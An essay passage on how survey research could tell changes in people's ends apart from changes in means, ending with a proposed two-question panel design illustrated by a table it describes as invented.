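Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, define value change as a change in how someone rates or ranks values on a questionnaire, on the grounds that people know what their values are. They suggest that surroundings can change people's values by repeatedly calling certain values to mind without their noticing, or that something can make people think about their values and revise them. In their example of the first, a newcomer from a country that stresses duty to the group is invited to a spa by her flatmate. The local language makes her think of pleasure before cost, and if this happens every day, pleasure may become more important to her.

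Their definition is convenient, but it includes changes that have nothing to do with ends. They describe an experiment in which American and Chinese participants did a task that made them think in terms of either "I" or "we". Immediately afterwards, the participants' ratings of individualistic and collectivistic values shifted to match. A short exercise is unlikely to have given them new ends.

Scarcity can also change a rating. Finnish schoolchildren and students rated security higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than similar groups had before. They may have wanted safety as much as before but felt less sure of having it.

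New beliefs can have the same effect. A father who wants his children to be obedient only so that they can earn a living may stop wanting this when he learns that employers now prefer staff who question instructions. People in Hong Kong may have come to value responsibility in children for a similar reason.

A survey question's subject can change while its wording stays the same. Of Kiley and Vaisey's 183 questions, the one with the strongest signs of lasting change was about confidence in the executive branch of the US government. Nearly all of that change came from the panel that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Someone who trusted one president and not the other could change her answer without changing any of her values. The meanings of words such as "family" and "marriage" may also broaden over time.

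### Liberal values and self-interest

Even a real and lasting change in moral opinions may be a change of means. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that societies have converged on liberal values because people came to recognise that these values are correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues instead that large numbers of people adopt liberal values out of self-interest. Prosperous societies are also better at suppressing violence, and people in them find it easier to empathise with others.

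The divergence study complicates both arguments, since many of the values it tracked hardly changed in Asia and Africa over four decades. But Cofnas may still be right about the places where liberal values did spread.

Self-interest could have two different roles. A woman who wants to leave her husband may support legal divorce only because she needs it. Her support is then a means, and she would have no reason to keep it up if nobody she cared about needed a divorce. Self-interest may also explain how someone came to a view without being her reason for holding it. Another woman's unhappy marriage may have convinced her that nobody should have to stay in one, and she may go on defending the right to divorce even when she loses friends or money by doing so. In that case she has acquired an end. The World Values Survey would not distinguish between the two women, because both would answer that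 divorce is justifiable.

Empathy is also hard to classify. Someone who comes to care about strangers may have a new terminal value, or may always have cared about suffering and only now noticed theirs. To tell which, an observer would have to know whether the person already cared about suffering before understanding what the strangers were going through.

### A panel that asks what would remain

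A better survey would ask about each value twice, the second time supposing that it no longer brought its usual benefit. After asking parents whether they want their children to be obedient, an interviewer could add: "Suppose that obedient children turned out no happier, safer or more successful than others. Would you still want yours to be obedient?" The table shows two invented results from asking the same parents both questions, then asking both again ten years later.

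| Share of parents | First survey | Ten years later, if a means lapsed | Ten years later, if an end changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want obedience | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Would still want it without the benefits | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| Want it only for the benefits | 25% | 5% | 25% |

An ordinary survey would show the same fall from 60% to 40% in both cases. The follow-up would show whether the parents who changed had wanted obedience only for what it did for their children. The interviewers would need to compare each parent's answers, because opposite changes among different parents could cancel out in the totals. They would also need to exclude other benefits of obedience, such as a quiet house, and ask what parents would give up for it, for instance by having them choose between a strict school and a cheaper one.

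Asking such questions may itself change people. Bardi and Goodwin cite experiments by Gregory Maio and others in which people who wrote down reasons for their values then changed those values. The interviewers should therefore ask only a random half of the parents the follow-up question. If the two halves later answer the ordinary question differently, the follow-up has influenced the parents who were asked it.

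Such a panel could study migration using countries that allocate visas by lottery. Researchers could interview all the applicants before the draw and compare the winners with the losers for at least ten years afterwards. Because chance would pick the winners, this would remove most of the problem that migrants choose where to live. Some winners would eventually go home, where obedience would bring its old benefits again. If they had stopped wanting obedience only because it was useless abroad, many of them should start wanting it again.
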